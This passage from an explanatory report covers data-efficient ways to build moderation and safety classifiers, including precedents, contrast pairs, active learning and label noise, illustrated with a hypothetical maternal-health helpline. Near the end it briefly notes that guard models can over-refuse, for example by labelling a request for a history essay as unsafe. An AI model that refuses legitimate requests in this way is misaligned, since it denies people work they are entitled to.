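A month later, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) reported nearly the opposite in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. They tested Jev and Laya, two models that read text as a language model does but return a choice or a probability instead of a written answer. Each model received all the rules of a community or platform and had to pick the one a comment broke, or "no rules broken". The researchers then repeated the test with the five most similar precedents added to the rules.

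The precedents raised Jev's accuracy from 53% to 65% in six large Reddit communities, from 48% to 54% across a wider range of Reddit communities, and from 29% to 52% on Facebook's hate-speech policy, which has 41 categories. Half the Reddit comments broke no rule, so 54% is only slightly better than the 50% a model would score by always answering "no rules broken". However, the precedents hardly changed how often Jev passed acceptable comments. Most of the gain came from Jev naming the right rule for more violations.

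Laya benefited less. Its accuracy fell by 1.4 points in the six large communities and rose by 1.4 points in the wider test. On the Facebook policy, it went from 6% to 15%, but it flagged almost every sentence with or without precedents.

Majumdar and colleagues replaced the detailed policy with precedents, whereas Mazzoni and Failla added precedents to it. This difference could explain why precedents brought no overall gain on Bluesky, but not why similar precedents did so much worse there than prototypes.

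A likely reason is that the retrieved Bluesky precedents covered only one side of the boundary. Every precedent that resembled an ordinary user's post came from the posts that Bluesky had moderated, while the safe examples came only from verified organisations. A post swearing about a late train would therefore be compared with ten angry posts marked "rude" and ten announcements from universities or newspapers marked safe, and every precedent similar to it would be a violation. On Reddit, the nearest precedents could be violations or acceptable comments from the same community, so retrieval could give the model something close to a contrast pair.

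Mazzoni and Failla also ran Jev on ModerationBench, using the five most similar posts from the benchmark, whether safe or unsafe. Its recall rose from 73% to 84%, while its false positive rate rose only from about 11% to 12%. This supports the explanation, but it is not a clean test. The models received captions instead of pictures and no written policy, and about 30% of the posts were violations. The precedents were also labelled by the same researchers whose verdicts determined the score. Majumdar and colleagues had used Bluesky's decisions instead, and disagreed with about one in six of them in a sample they checked. Posts by organisations may also have been easy to classify, since their nearest neighbours were probably other harmless posts by organisations.

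A better experiment would keep the model, policy and posts fixed and vary only whether the similar precedents come from one side of the boundary or both. Until someone runs it, an organisation that collects precedents would be wise to keep acceptable cases that look like violations. Moderation logs tend to omit these because moderators usually don't record decisions to take no action.

Putting five precedents in a prompt also requires far more than five labels. Jev's came from a pool of about 3,200 labelled sentences for the Facebook policy, and roughly 1,400 to 3,200 labelled comments in each of the six large Reddit communities. The benefit seems to depend on the pool's size. When Mazzoni and Failla restricted the precedents to the dataset's training portion and gave Jev longer versions of the texts, it gained 11 points in the six largest communities but only 4 across the wider range. A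 helpline in a new country has no such archive, so these results support large local datasets at least as much as small ones.

They also suggest that labels are still needed when the policy is good. In one version of the Facebook test, the researchers removed the written rules and replaced the category names with arbitrary codes, so Jev had only the five precedents. It then judged correctly whether a sentence broke any rule 83% of the time, compared with 71% with the policy alone and 77% with both. Jev could choose only among the categories that appeared in the precedents, which may have made the task easier. Even so, the precedents clearly contained information that the written policy lacked.

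### Drafting the policy by machine

A new organisation may not have a detailed policy to start from. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to produce one from a single-sentence definition, such as one for harassment. Their system has a language model write search queries about points that the definition leaves unclear. The model extracts rules from the web pages it finds, removes irrelevant ones, merges duplicates and sorts the rest into sections. It then looks for gaps and searches again, for a total of three rounds. In the one domain where the researchers tracked the rules over five rounds, the first round produced about three quarters of the final set.

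They tested the drafts with two small models on OpenAI's public moderation dataset. With only the one-sentence definition, the models had average F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.81. The drafts raised these to 0.79 and 0.83. With six randomly chosen labelled examples, the averages were 0.71 and 0.74, worse than with the definition alone.

The researchers ran a harder test on advertisements from Taboola, an advertising company with an expert-written policy. They replaced one section of that policy at a time and measured how well GPT-4o classified the relevant advertisements.

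| Section replaced | One sentence (F1) | Machine draft (F1) | Expert section (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading content | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Financial claims | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Exploitative content | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Offensive content | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

On average, the machine drafts closed about 40% of the gap between a one-sentence definition and the expert's section. They nearly matched the expert on exploitative content, which public guidance covers well, but fell far short on financial claims, where the company has its own requirements for wording and disclaimers. Searching would not reveal choices specific to one company. For example, the expert rules that Wu and colleagues print prohibit close-ups of forced smiles that show teeth, pictures of celebrities who died in the last six months, and sensational stories about the Amish, but permit coffins and urns.

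The drafts also contained rules that an expert would delete at once. The system derived one, that sexual messages often use fewer first-person pronouns, from a newspaper article about sex offenders. It based another, that harmless-looking idioms can desensitise people to violence, on a page that gave "bite the bullet" as an example. A guard model that applied the second rule would produce the false alarms that detailed rules should prevent. GPT-4o and the two small models date from 2024, and newer models may need less help with general categories like violence, but someone would still have to supply a company's private rules.

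### How borderline cases change the rule

Experts often cannot write the complete policy because they have not yet decided what it should be. For *Agile Deliberation*, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) interviewed five content moderation experts and found that they usually start with a rough definition and refine it by looking for borderline cases. The researchers then built a tool that searches for these cases.

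The running example is "healthy food". The tool first proposes subcategories, such as fresh fruit or fried fast food, and the user decides which belong. A language model then generates cases that the definition leaves open, such as salads with a lot of mayonnaise, and the tool finds pictures of them. The user labels these pictures and sees what the classifier decided and why. If the user's label differs from the classifier's, the user gives a short reason, for instance that this salad has too much cream but a light drizzle would be fine. The tool uses the reason to write several new versions of the definition and keeps the one that best fits all the labels so far.

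A label with a reason conveys more than a label alone. Labelling one salad "not healthy" doesn't show whether the problem is the cream, the croutons or the size of the bowl. The remark about a light drizzle shows which feature matters and roughly where the limit is, and it also applies to dishes other than salads.

Wang and colleagues chose cases that were ambiguous in meaning rather than those on which the classifier reported the least confidence, because a classifier can be very confident about cases that people find ambiguous and unsure about cases that people find easy. In 18 sessions of an hour and a half with non-experts, the resulting classifiers had an F1 10.5% higher than a classifier built without this process, 7.5% higher than an automatic method that split the concept into parts without the user's help, and just over 3% higher than classifiers based on definitions that users refined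 by hand. The tool therefore added only a little to what people achieved by thinking about borderline cases themselves. Each user was also defining a personal concept, whereas an organisation has to get several people to agree.

Two researchers labelled ModerationBench. They first labelled 100 posts independently, discussed every disagreement and wrote rules for the difficult cases, such as artistic nudity and figurative threats. They then labelled the 1,000 random posts and disagreed on 31. They settled 21 of these by discussion, which led them to refine the guidelines further, and a third person decided the other 10. Most of their disagreements across the whole benchmark concerned rudeness, intolerance and threats.

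Disagreement between models can point to the same gaps before any expert has labelled anything. One post in the benchmark reads "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma 4 labelled it a threat and cited the rule against promoting violence, while Qwen 3.5 passed it and cited the rule that allows vigorous debate. The policy contains both rules, but nothing in it determines which takes priority here. Two of the researchers reviewed posts on which these models disagreed, and their agreement about which model was right had a kappa of only 0.27. Many of these disagreements therefore came from questions the policy left open, which a better model could not have answered either.

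### From a draft to a short list of questions

Clinicians at the invented helpline, which has 500 expert labels, could write a draft policy, perhaps starting from a machine-written one, and concentrate on local rules and exceptions. They would then have two different models apply the draft to 10,000 unlabelled messages and cite the rule behind each verdict. Because emergencies are rare, they would also ask a model to invent borderline messages for each rule. They would delete and reorder rules to check whether the models are using the draft. If they are not, the helpline should change the model before it uses any labels.

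Suppose the models disagree on 300 messages. Many of these will raise the same question, such as whether light bleeding still needs a nurse if the woman saw a doctor about it yesterday, so the helpline should sort them by question. If the messages raise 20 questions in all, two clinicians could each judge five messages per question, chosen to differ in the detail at issue, for a total of 200 labels. The clinicians should also write a sentence explaining each verdict.

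When the clinicians agree, the helpline adds their answer to the policy as a rule or an exception and keeps the messages on both sides of it as precedents. When they disagree, more labels will not help until someone with the authority to decide settles the question. The helpline then reruns the models with the revised policy, and any remaining disagreements become the next list of questions.

The helpline still has 300 labels. It should use some of them on messages the two models agreed on, because both models may lack the same knowledge. If neither has learned about a local taboo, both will pass the messages that violate it, and those messages will never appear on the list.

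## Choosing which cases to label

The helpline has 300 expert labels left and about 100,000 messages a month to choose from. Comparing two models showed where its draft policy was unclear, but could not show the mistakes that both models make. The messages the clinicians should label next depend on which wrong rules still fit all their labels so far.

### What each kind of case eliminates

Labelling randomly chosen messages eliminates rules that are often wrong, but a rule that misjudges only one message in 1,000 has a 74% chance of matching all the labels in a random sample of 300. A random sample also shows roughly how common emergencies are, while every other way of choosing messages distorts that estimate.

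Labelling prototypes, or typical cases, eliminates rules that get a whole class wrong. For example, labelling a message about heavy bleeding and dizziness as one that must go to a nurse eliminates any rule that counts only fevers as emergencies. But all sensible rules classify typical cases the same way, so these labels do little to locate the boundary.

A case is uncertain when the current model scores it near 0.5, halfway between acceptable and violation. The rules that the model could still learn classify such a case differently, so either label eliminates some of them. But labelling only uncertain cases never selects a message that the model confidently misclassifies, such as one about a dangerous local remedy that the model mistakes for an ordinary herbal tea.

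To find diverse cases, software turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, then sorts the messages into clusters and picks some from each. This can expose a confident mistake about a whole kind of message, such as the one about the remedy. But many labels go to clusters that every candidate already gets right.

A contrast pair eliminates rules that rely on something the two cases have in common. It can do this with very few labels, but somebody has to find or write the pair.

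### A contrast pair for the helpline

Suppose the clinicians follow Noora Health's rule that reduced fetal movement is an emergency in the second and third trimesters but not in the first. So far they have labelled one message about fetal movement. A woman who is 30 weeks pregnant writes that her baby has hardly moved since yesterday, and the clinicians want a nurse to see the message. At least four rules fit that label. The table shows where this message and three others would go under each rule.

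| Message | Rule: any mention of movement | Rule: any reduced movement | Rule: reduced movement after first trimester | Rule: anything after first trimester | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 weeks, baby has hardly moved | Nurse | Nurse | Nurse | Nurse | Nurse |
| 10 weeks, baby has hardly moved | Nurse | Nurse | Chatbot | Chatbot | Chatbot |
| 30 weeks, baby is kicking as usual | Nurse | Chatbot | Chatbot | Nurse | Chatbot |
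| 8 weeks, which fish are safe to eat? | Chatbot | Chatbot | Chatbot | Chatbot | Chatbot |

The two messages about a baby that has hardly moved form a contrast pair, because only the week of pregnancy differs. The label on the 10-week message eliminates both rules that ignore the week. The message about normal kicking forms another pair with the original message, and its label eliminates the rule that looks only at the week. Three labels are enough to eliminate every rule except the right one. Labelling the question about fish eliminates no rules, and most messages in a random sample would resemble it.

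The pair at 10 and 30 weeks doesn't show the exact week where the boundary falls. Another pair at 13 and 15 weeks would narrow it down, though a sentence in the policy would do so with less effort. These labels also don't show how to handle bleeding or fever. Each pair settles one detail, and someone has to suspect that the detail matters before writing a pair to test it.

### Making pairs by editing

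A language model can change a real emergency one detail at a time, leaving the clinicians to judge each version. Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) automated a similar process for images in *SafetyPairs*. They started with unsafe images from an existing dataset, each with a written policy and the reason the image violated it. GPT-4o wrote an instruction for a small edit that would remove the violation, and an image editor carried it out. GPT-4o then checked the result by answering about five yes-or-no questions on what should have changed and what should have stayed the same.

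They edited images only from unsafe to safe because, they explain, a safe image can become unsafe in many ways, but most unsafe images contain just one unsafe element, such as a weapon. This fits the result from teaching theory that removing one condition at a time from a violation shows which conditions are necessary. It also suggests that a helpline should start from its few real emergencies and edit them into acceptable messages.

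The automatic check rejected 72% of the edits, and the researchers rejected 23% of the rest by eye. About one edit in five survived, and they ended up with 1,510 pairs. Text is easier to edit than images, so a smaller share of edits to helpline messages would probably fail, but a clinician would still have to confirm every verdict.

The researchers used the pairs to train linear probes on 2 to 32 images per class. A linear probe is a small classifier that draws one flat boundary through the embeddings of a pretrained image model. Adding the edited safe versions of the unsafe images improved the probes' results on unseen ordinary images. With so few examples, a probe can easily rely on an irrelevant feature, such as the unsafe images being darker, and an edited version with the same lighting prevents this. However, the edited images were added to the originals, so part of the gain may just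 reflect a larger training set.

Pairs are also harder to classify. Helbling and colleagues tested eight general models, and all were less accurate on the pairs than on the source dataset, by 0.2 to 5 percentage points, even though the prompt included the policy. The models' most common mistake was to pass both images in a pair.

Contrast has helped with text as well. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier. Early versions flagged the phrase "black women" as hateful. To correct this, the team wrote templates saying that something "is selfish" or "is foolish". They filled in the subject with either a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which made it harmless. The classifier could no longer rely on the insult or the word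 "black" alone. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised its score for hateful content from 0.42 to 0.55, on a measure that summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. The templates determined the labels, so nobody had to judge the examples one by one.

### How Google looks for pairs in real traffic

Google's advertising business searches for likely pairs among real advertisements instead of writing them. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe the procedure with clickbait as the example:

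1. A language model receives a description of clickbait and labels a large set of ads as clickbait or benign. Fewer than 1% of ads in production are clickbait, and the model misses many of them at this stage.
2. Software clusters the ads labelled clickbait and, separately, the ads labelled benign. Where a cluster of one kind overlaps a cluster of the other, the model may be confusing them.
3. In each overlap, the software finds ads that lie closest together but have opposite labels. If there are too many pairs for the experts to review, it gives priority to pairs that cover more of the search space.
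4. Experts judge the ads in these pairs.
5. The software splits the expert labels at random into a training set and a test set. It fine-tunes the model on the training set, and the improved model starts again at step 1.

The cycle ends when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or when it stops improving. The procedure chooses pairs where the model seems uncertain and draws them from different parts of the boundary for diversity.

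The opposite labels in step 3 come from the model, so the experts may find that a pair is not a contrast pair. About 40% of the final expert labels were violations. If every pair had been a real contrast pair, the share would have been 50%, so the experts must have given both ads the same verdict in at least a fifth of the pairs. Those labels are also useful, because they remove a boundary that the model drew where none exists.

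Krause and Chang tested the method on two tasks, one harder than the other, with two small models from Google's Gemini Nano family. The method ran for five or six rounds and produced between 250 and 450 training cases per task. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels per task, about 95% of them benign. The table shows agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

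| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Crowd workers | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Experts with one another | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The larger model improved by 55% to 65%, which brought it almost level with the crowd workers but left it far below the experts. The smaller model did not improve. It did as well with a few hundred labels as with 100,000, but its agreement was too low to be of much use.

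### What the Google experiment can't separate

These experiments reduced the training data 220- to 400-fold. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to production systems with larger models, for which Google has published no results. Experts also labelled a further 150 to 250 cases per task for testing. At least two experts judged each case, so training and testing together took roughly 800 to 1,400 individual verdicts per task.

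A larger problem is that the two sets of labels differed in three ways. Experts replaced crowd workers, the procedure replaced random sampling as the way to select cases, and the share of violations rose from 5% to 40%. Any of these could account for much of the gain. Krause and Chang report that, in their experience, expert labels reliably outperform crowdsourced ones only when the experts' agreement with one another (kappa) is above 0.8, which suggests that label quality matters a great deal.

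Two other comparisons would have helped. The crowdsourced data contained about 5,000 violations per task, enough to train a model on a balanced subset and measure the effect of balance alone. To isolate the effect of selection, experts could have labelled a few hundred ads drawn at random from those the first model had flagged and those it had passed, in proportions that gave the same balance. A plain random sample would not have been a fair comparison, because 450 random ads would contain fewer than five violations.

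The test cases came from the same procedure as the training cases, so the scores measure performance on ads that the model had found confusing, and a model trained on similar ads had an advantage. The scores can't be used to estimate how often either model would flag a harmless ad in ordinary traffic. The test sets were also small. With 150 cases, a kappa of 0.38 has a standard error of about 0.08, so chance could explain part of the improvement on the harder task. Chance is less likely to explain the improvement on the easier task.

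The experiment is good evidence that, at least for the larger model, a few hundred expert labels on well-chosen cases can beat 100,000 cheap labels, but it is much weaker evidence for this way of choosing the cases.

The same gap appears in *General Hazard Detection* (Ng, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which trained a vision-language model to decide whether photographs of traffic, construction sites and warehouses complied with safety rules, violated them or had nothing to do with them. The model answered two different prompts about each image. If the answers differed or the model reported low confidence, a person labelled the image. Otherwise, the model's answer served as a "pseudo-label". The table shows the average F1 over the three verdicts, with the number of human labels in brackets.

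| | All labels from people | Labels chosen by active learning | Fewer chosen labels, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.84 (4,035) | 0.84 (1,054) | 0.84 (863) |
| Construction | 0.84 (3,995) | 0.84 (1,362) | 0.81 (1,008) |
| Warehouses | 0.75 (4,000) | 0.87 (1,246) | 0.84 (961) |

Active learning reached the same level with 66% to 74% fewer human labels. But the reduction may come more from the pseudo-labels than from the choice of cases. No run tested this by having people label the same number of randomly chosen cases and the model label the rest. In the warehouse result, a model trained entirely on human labels also did much worse than one that learned mostly from pseudo-labels. That is unexpected, so something else, such as variation between training runs, probably affected the scores.

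People wrote short explanations of what in the image decided the verdict, and the system added them to the prompt if they did not disrupt its answers on earlier cases. With the same number of labels, this raised F1 by 4 to 7 points. On traffic, 863 labels with explanations did as well as 4,035 without.

### Finding rare violations

Choosing which cases to label matters most when violations are rare. When OpenAI built its moderation classifier, Markov and colleagues found that only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. By the 3/p rule, they would have had to label about 7,500 random prompts for a 95% chance of finding at least one about self-harm, and about 17,600 for at least one hateful threat.

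The team scored a large random sample of production traffic with the latest classifier and chose cases to label in three ways. Some were chosen at random, so that part of the data still reflected real traffic. Others scored above a threshold for some category, which made them likely violations. The rest had scores closest to 0.5. The system then adjusted the mixture to keep any one source of messages from dominating.

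Unlike Google, OpenAI compared its method, active learning, with random choice. Both versions started from the same 6,000 labelled examples from public data and went through three rounds. In each round, the classifier scored 500,000 messages, people labelled about 2,000 of them, and the team retrained the classifier. Of the messages chosen randomly, 3.4% were violations of any kind, compared with about 40% of those chosen by active learning. For hateful threats, the shares were 0.03% and 0.67%, or about 2 and 40 examples respectively over the three rounds.

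After three rounds, the classifier trained on chosen cases was better in every category, and up to ten times better in the rare ones. The method mixed three kinds of cases, so the experiment doesn't show which contributed most. Much of the gain probably came from simply having more violations to learn from, since two examples of a category are hardly enough to learn anything.

*Is More Data Better?* (2022) supports this with an experiment on abusive language, which simulated active learning on two already labelled datasets. A pretrained language model trained on 300 chosen examples beat a baseline trained on all 20,000. The advantage of active learning over random choice grew as the researchers lowered the share of abusive messages.

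A helpline where 1% of messages are emergencies is in a better position than OpenAI was, although some types of emergency will be much rarer. If its clinicians label 100 messages that a model flags as likely emergencies, they may find dozens of real ones, whereas 100 random messages would contain about one. The false alarms are also useful, because they are acceptable messages that resemble emergencies.

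### Starting without a single violation

OpenAI's method needs a classifier that can already recognise some violations. The cold start problem is having no labelled examples to build one with.

Markov and colleagues started with public datasets and synthetic text from GPT-3. For self-harm, their prompts specified the narrator, the person's age, when the event happened, the type of text, the quality of the spelling and a random word that had to appear. One prompt asked for a forum post by a young teenage girl about a friend, which had to mention a camera but never use the phrase "self-harm". These details made the examples more varied and kept the classifier from relying on that phrase.

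Synthetic data was enough to start the process but not to produce an accurate classifier. A classifier trained on public data scored 0.06 for self-harm on production traffic. Adding the 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised this to 0.09, and adding 60,000 labelled production messages raised it to 0.62. For extremely graphic violence, the synthetic examples lowered the score from 0.17 to 0.09. In a separate experiment, the team already had plenty of good labels and added a large amount of unchecked synthetic text, labelled according to what the prompt had asked for. This made the classifier worse.

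Cold start is a smaller problem today because a language model with a written policy can do the first round of sorting, as in step 1 of Google's procedure. It remains a problem for norms the model hasn't learned, such as a warning against the local remedy. The helpline could look for real examples in clinic records and ask clinicians to write messages that would worry them but not an outsider.

Where there are no such examples, the first labels should probably go to typical cases from different clusters. *To Label or Not to Label* (Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2025) points out that methods that select typical cases work particularly well when few cases can be labelled. Uncertainty scores from a model that has seen ten labels mean little, but unlabelled messages can be clustered from the start. The helpline could label the most typical message in each of 50 clusters, then move on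 to uncertain cases and contrast pairs once the model's scores are informative.

### When random choice does just as well

Active learning has a poor record outside the experiments that introduced it. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) found that its benefits did not carry over reliably from one model or task to another. This matters more in practice than in research, because an organisation uses up its labels on the first strategy it tries, while a researcher with a fully labelled dataset can try ten and report the best.

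They also found that cases chosen for one model were not consistently better than random ones for training its successor. A helpline will probably use its labels for several successive models, so it has good reason to prefer cases that are informative about the policy itself. The pair at 10 and 30 weeks will still distinguish between the same rules when the model changes, but next year's model may easily classify a message that scored 0.5 this year.

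*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) examined why active learning can fail in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. A wide variety of active learning methods did no better than random choice across five models and four datasets. The methods kept selecting groups of questions that the models could not learn to answer, such as those about text in the image or those that required outside knowledge, because the models stayed uncertain about these questions however many labels they received. Removing such questions from the pool made active learning much more efficient.

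On a helpline, garbled voice transcriptions, messages that refer to a photo the software can't see, and questions on which the clinicians disagree could have the same effect. If several labels in one cluster don't reduce the model's uncertainty, it would be sensible to stop labelling there and find out why.

*Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test so far, covering about 4.6 million combinations of dataset, strategy, model, batch size and starting conditions. Averaged over all combinations, only margin-based strategies beat random choice. These pick the case for which the model's two most likely classes have the closest scores. On most datasets, the strategies tested differed by less than 1%, and none did well everywhere. Two implementations of the same strategy could also give quite different results. Small subsets of the experiments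 often produced contradictory rankings, which probably explains why earlier studies recommended different strategies.

For three reasons, these results may understate how much it helps to choose which cases to label when violations are rare. Every run started with at least one labelled example of each class, so no strategy had to find the first violation. The main score weighted each class by its size, so even a large gain on a class with 1% of the cases would hardly have changed the score. And the models were small conventional classifiers without the prior knowledge of a language model.

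The last point could also work the other way, because pretraining may leave less for active learning to add. Machnio and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to the learning curves of several strategies on standard image datasets. In its simplest form, the share of the problem that the labels cover after n rounds is

coverage = 1 − (1 − δ)^n

where δ is the share covered by a single round. The full version has further parameters for how early and how fast accuracy rises. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten equally common classes, with rounds of 20 labels, margin-based selection without pretrained embeddings had a δ of 0.094. With pretrained embeddings, its δ was 0.535, but random selection with the same embeddings had a δ of 0.536. Pretraining therefore made a very large difference to coverage, and choosing the cases made none. Equal values of δ don't guarantee equal accuracy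 at every budget, since the other parameters can differ.

These results are compatible with OpenAI's. Each class in CIFAR-10 makes up a tenth of the images, so even a fairly small random sample includes plenty of each, and a pretrained model needs little help telling them apart. By contrast, a random sample of 6,000 of OpenAI's messages contained two hateful threats. The evidence suggests that choosing cases deliberately helps a safety classifier mainly by finding violations, and that refining the boundary between well-represented classes brings a smaller and less reliable gain. The helpline should therefore choose cases deliberately until it has several examples of each type of emergency, along with acceptable messages that resemble them. After that, it has little reason to use an elaborate selection method.

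Published labelling budgets also tend to leave out some of the labels used. *Train Smarter, Not Harder* (Omar, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on six text datasets, including one on toxic comments. Each run started with 200 labels and ended with 1,000, but this budget left out another 477 to 1,596 labels per dataset, which were used to decide when to stop training and to track progress. Even the smallest of these extra sets would have used up almost all of the helpline's original 500. The study compared retraining a classifier from scratch after each round with continuing from the previous version, and the final F1 scores were nearly the same. Continuing was faster, but retraining gave more accurate probabilities, which uncertainty-based selection depends on. With a few hundred labels, retraining takes so little time that a helpline might as well do it every round.

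## Who should label, and what local data adds

The helpline now has a list of messages worth labelling. Two clinicians read them and disagree about some. The right next step depends on why they disagree.

When two labellers disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, such as reading "10 weeks" as "10 months". The policy may be unclear, so that two careful people apply it differently. Or the labellers may understand the policy and each other but hold different views on, say, whether the chatbot should discuss contraception with an unmarried woman.

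A short conversation in which each clinician explains her label and names the rule behind it will often show why they disagree. A clinician who made a slip will withdraw her label at once. If both cite the same sentence but read it differently, or cite two rules that conflict, the helpline should rewrite the policy and have them relabel every message that raises the same question. If they still disagree once the wording is clear, someone with authority has to choose.

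*FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) examines such disagreements. It presents a guard model for Arabic and English that scores answers for safety and for how well they fit Arab norms. To test the model, the researchers had three bilingual annotators, two in Egypt and one in Sudan, rate 1,448 answers to culturally sensitive questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then examined the 17 answers with the widest spread of ratings. Five looked like labelling mistakes, and four concerned questions on which people really differ, such as criticism of religion. Four others contained invented people or rules, and one confused Israel's conquest of Palestine with Islam's. The remaining three answered factual questions on sensitive subjects, such as LGBTQ+ regulations in Western countries, and some annotators may have felt uncomfortable rating them.

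Unclear instructions may explain some of the answers with invented content. The top rating was for "highly respectful, accurate, and sensitive" answers, so an answer that was respectful but false had no obvious rating. These were the most extreme cases out of 1,448, and the proportions may differ among ordinary disagreements.

### What careless errors cost

Suppose each label has an independent chance ρ of being wrong. In cases where the right rule and a wrong rule disagree, a share 1 − ρ of the labels supports the right rule and a share ρ supports the wrong one, so the right rule's lead is only 1 − 2ρ times what it would be with clean labels. Random variation grows with the square root of the number of labels, so it takes about 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many labels to make the lead equally clear. As a rule of thumb, a noisy label is equivalent to (1 − 2ρ)² clean ones.

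At an error rate of 20%, each label is worth (1 − 2 × 0.2)², or 0.36, of a clean one. If the helpline has 300 messages judged once each, the labels are worth about 108 clean ones. It could instead have three people judge each of 100 messages and take the majority verdict. That verdict is wrong when at least two of the three are wrong, which happens with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. The 100 verdicts are worth 100 × (1 − 2 × 0.104)², or about 63 clean labels.

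Under this rule, labelling new cases is better than relabelling the same ones at every error rate. Labelling three different cases is always worth three times as much as labelling one, while a majority vote of three labels on one case is worth at most 2.25 times as much.

The helpline can't observe ρ, but it can estimate a label's value from how often two judges agree. If errors are random and equally likely on both sides of the boundary, the value of a label, measured in clean labels, is twice the agreement rate minus one. Noora Health's two clinicians agreed on 83% of queries, so under that assumption a label from either of them would be worth 0.66 clean labels, and 300 such labels would be worth about 198. When half of the cases are violations, this value equals Cohen's kappa.

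The rule of thumb fails when violations are rare. A random sample of 300 messages contains about three emergencies. If a clinician wrongly flags 2% of the other 297, she adds six false emergencies to the three real ones. A second opinion on the nine flagged messages would take nine extra labels and remove nearly all the false ones, but it would not recover an emergency she missed. Second opinions are also worth getting on precedents, because the model will use the same label repeatedly.

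### When everyone makes the same mistake

All of this depends on the errors being independent. Suppose the helpline hires labellers from abroad, and one message in five contains a local expression they all misread. Their error rate is again 20%, but every label on those messages supports the same wrong rule. With 300 labels, 60 are wrong in the same way, and with 3,000, 600 are. The extra labels only make the classifier more confident in the mistake. A majority vote doesn't help when all three labellers misread these messages, and if one of the three is a local clinician who reads them correctly, the other two outvote her.

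When labellers share an error, a second opinion is therefore worth more than a new case, unlike when errors are random, provided it comes from someone who wouldn't make the same mistake. If a local clinician rechecks 30 of the outsiders' labels, the chance that she finds none of these errors is 0.8^30, or about 0.1%. The errors she finds will also involve the same few expressions, which careless slips would not. Kappa among the outsiders can't reveal these errors, because people who all misread a phrase agree about it. Google's condition that experts reach a kappa above 0.8 therefore only makes sense if the experts know the local expressions.

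Language models can also share errors. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) used them to write and label training data for a Southeast Asian guard model. When 32 native speakers checked 100 samples each, they found 8.24% poor in both writing and labelling. Most of the bad samples were in Burmese, where the text sometimes switched between Burmese, Thai and English, which led to wrong labels. Only four of the 32 checkers were Burmese, so at least about a third of the Burmese samples they checked must have been bad, whereas 8.24% in every language would have been tolerable.

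### What a majority vote hides

When people disagree about norms, a majority vote can hide the disagreement without correcting any error. Suppose the helpline serves two communities, one with 70% of its users and the other with 30%. A chatbot reply would offend 10% of the larger community and 80% of the smaller one, or 31% of users overall. A majority vote among three randomly chosen users would reject the reply about 23% of the time, compared with about 2% for a vote among 25. Adding raters makes the label more stable but less likely to reflect the smaller community's objection.

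The total of 31% could equally mean that about three in ten people in each community object, in which case a separate rule for the smaller community would achieve nothing. The *DICES Dataset* (2023) keeps the information needed to tell these cases apart. It contains conversations with AI systems, each rated for safety by many people, and shows how the ratings are distributed by age, gender and racial or ethnic group. Developers can compare different ways of combining the ratings instead of receiving a single verdict.

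How many raters a case needs depends on what the helpline wants to know. If 30% of people object to a message, three raters will be unanimous 37% of the time, while ten will be unanimous only about 3% of the time. Comparing groups takes more raters. If 70% of one community objects to a message and 30% of the other does, the helpline would need about 20 raters from each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. At 40 labels per message, its 300 labels would cover seven messages.

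Spreading the raters over many messages that raise the same question would take fewer labels. Twenty people from each community could each judge a different message about contraception, and the 40 labels would show whether the communities differ on the subject, though not on any particular message. Each label has to come from a different person, because two clinicians who judge 20 messages each would show only what those two clinicians think.

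Once the helpline knows that two groups disagree, it can set a separate boundary for each, pass the disputed messages to a person, or follow the stricter group. Fatehkia and colleagues chose something like the last option for their training data. They used four language models as judges and averaged their scores for safety, but took the lowest score for cultural fit. Taking the lowest score protects a minority view, but it can increase over-refusal because a single oversensitive judge determines the result.

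When people disagree about whether a request is safe, a single label can hide that disagreement from the model trained on it. *IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the training data of its guard model for Indian languages. A user asks in Marathi for help with an essay supporting the British Raj, and the label is "unsafe", in the category of identity hate. Some Indian readers would agree with that label, but a history teacher might set the same essay as an exercise in argument.

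### How few local examples hate speech needed

Early work on hate speech suggested that a system needs only a few local examples. In *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models for five languages other than English. A small amount of data in the target language was enough for strong performance, and the benefit of adding more fell off exponentially. Training on English data first partly made up for missing local data and helped the models generalise.

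Current models should need even fewer labelled examples. But most countries share the concept of hate speech to some extent, so the experiments are weaker evidence about a norm that exists in only one place.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes ConsistentGuard, a guard model that outperformed larger classifiers after training on only 1,000 samples. Its developers trained it to reason before giving a verdict and to reason consistently across languages, so the samples did not have to cover every local expression. However, they could not supply local facts that the model lacked.

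### Local comments in Singapore

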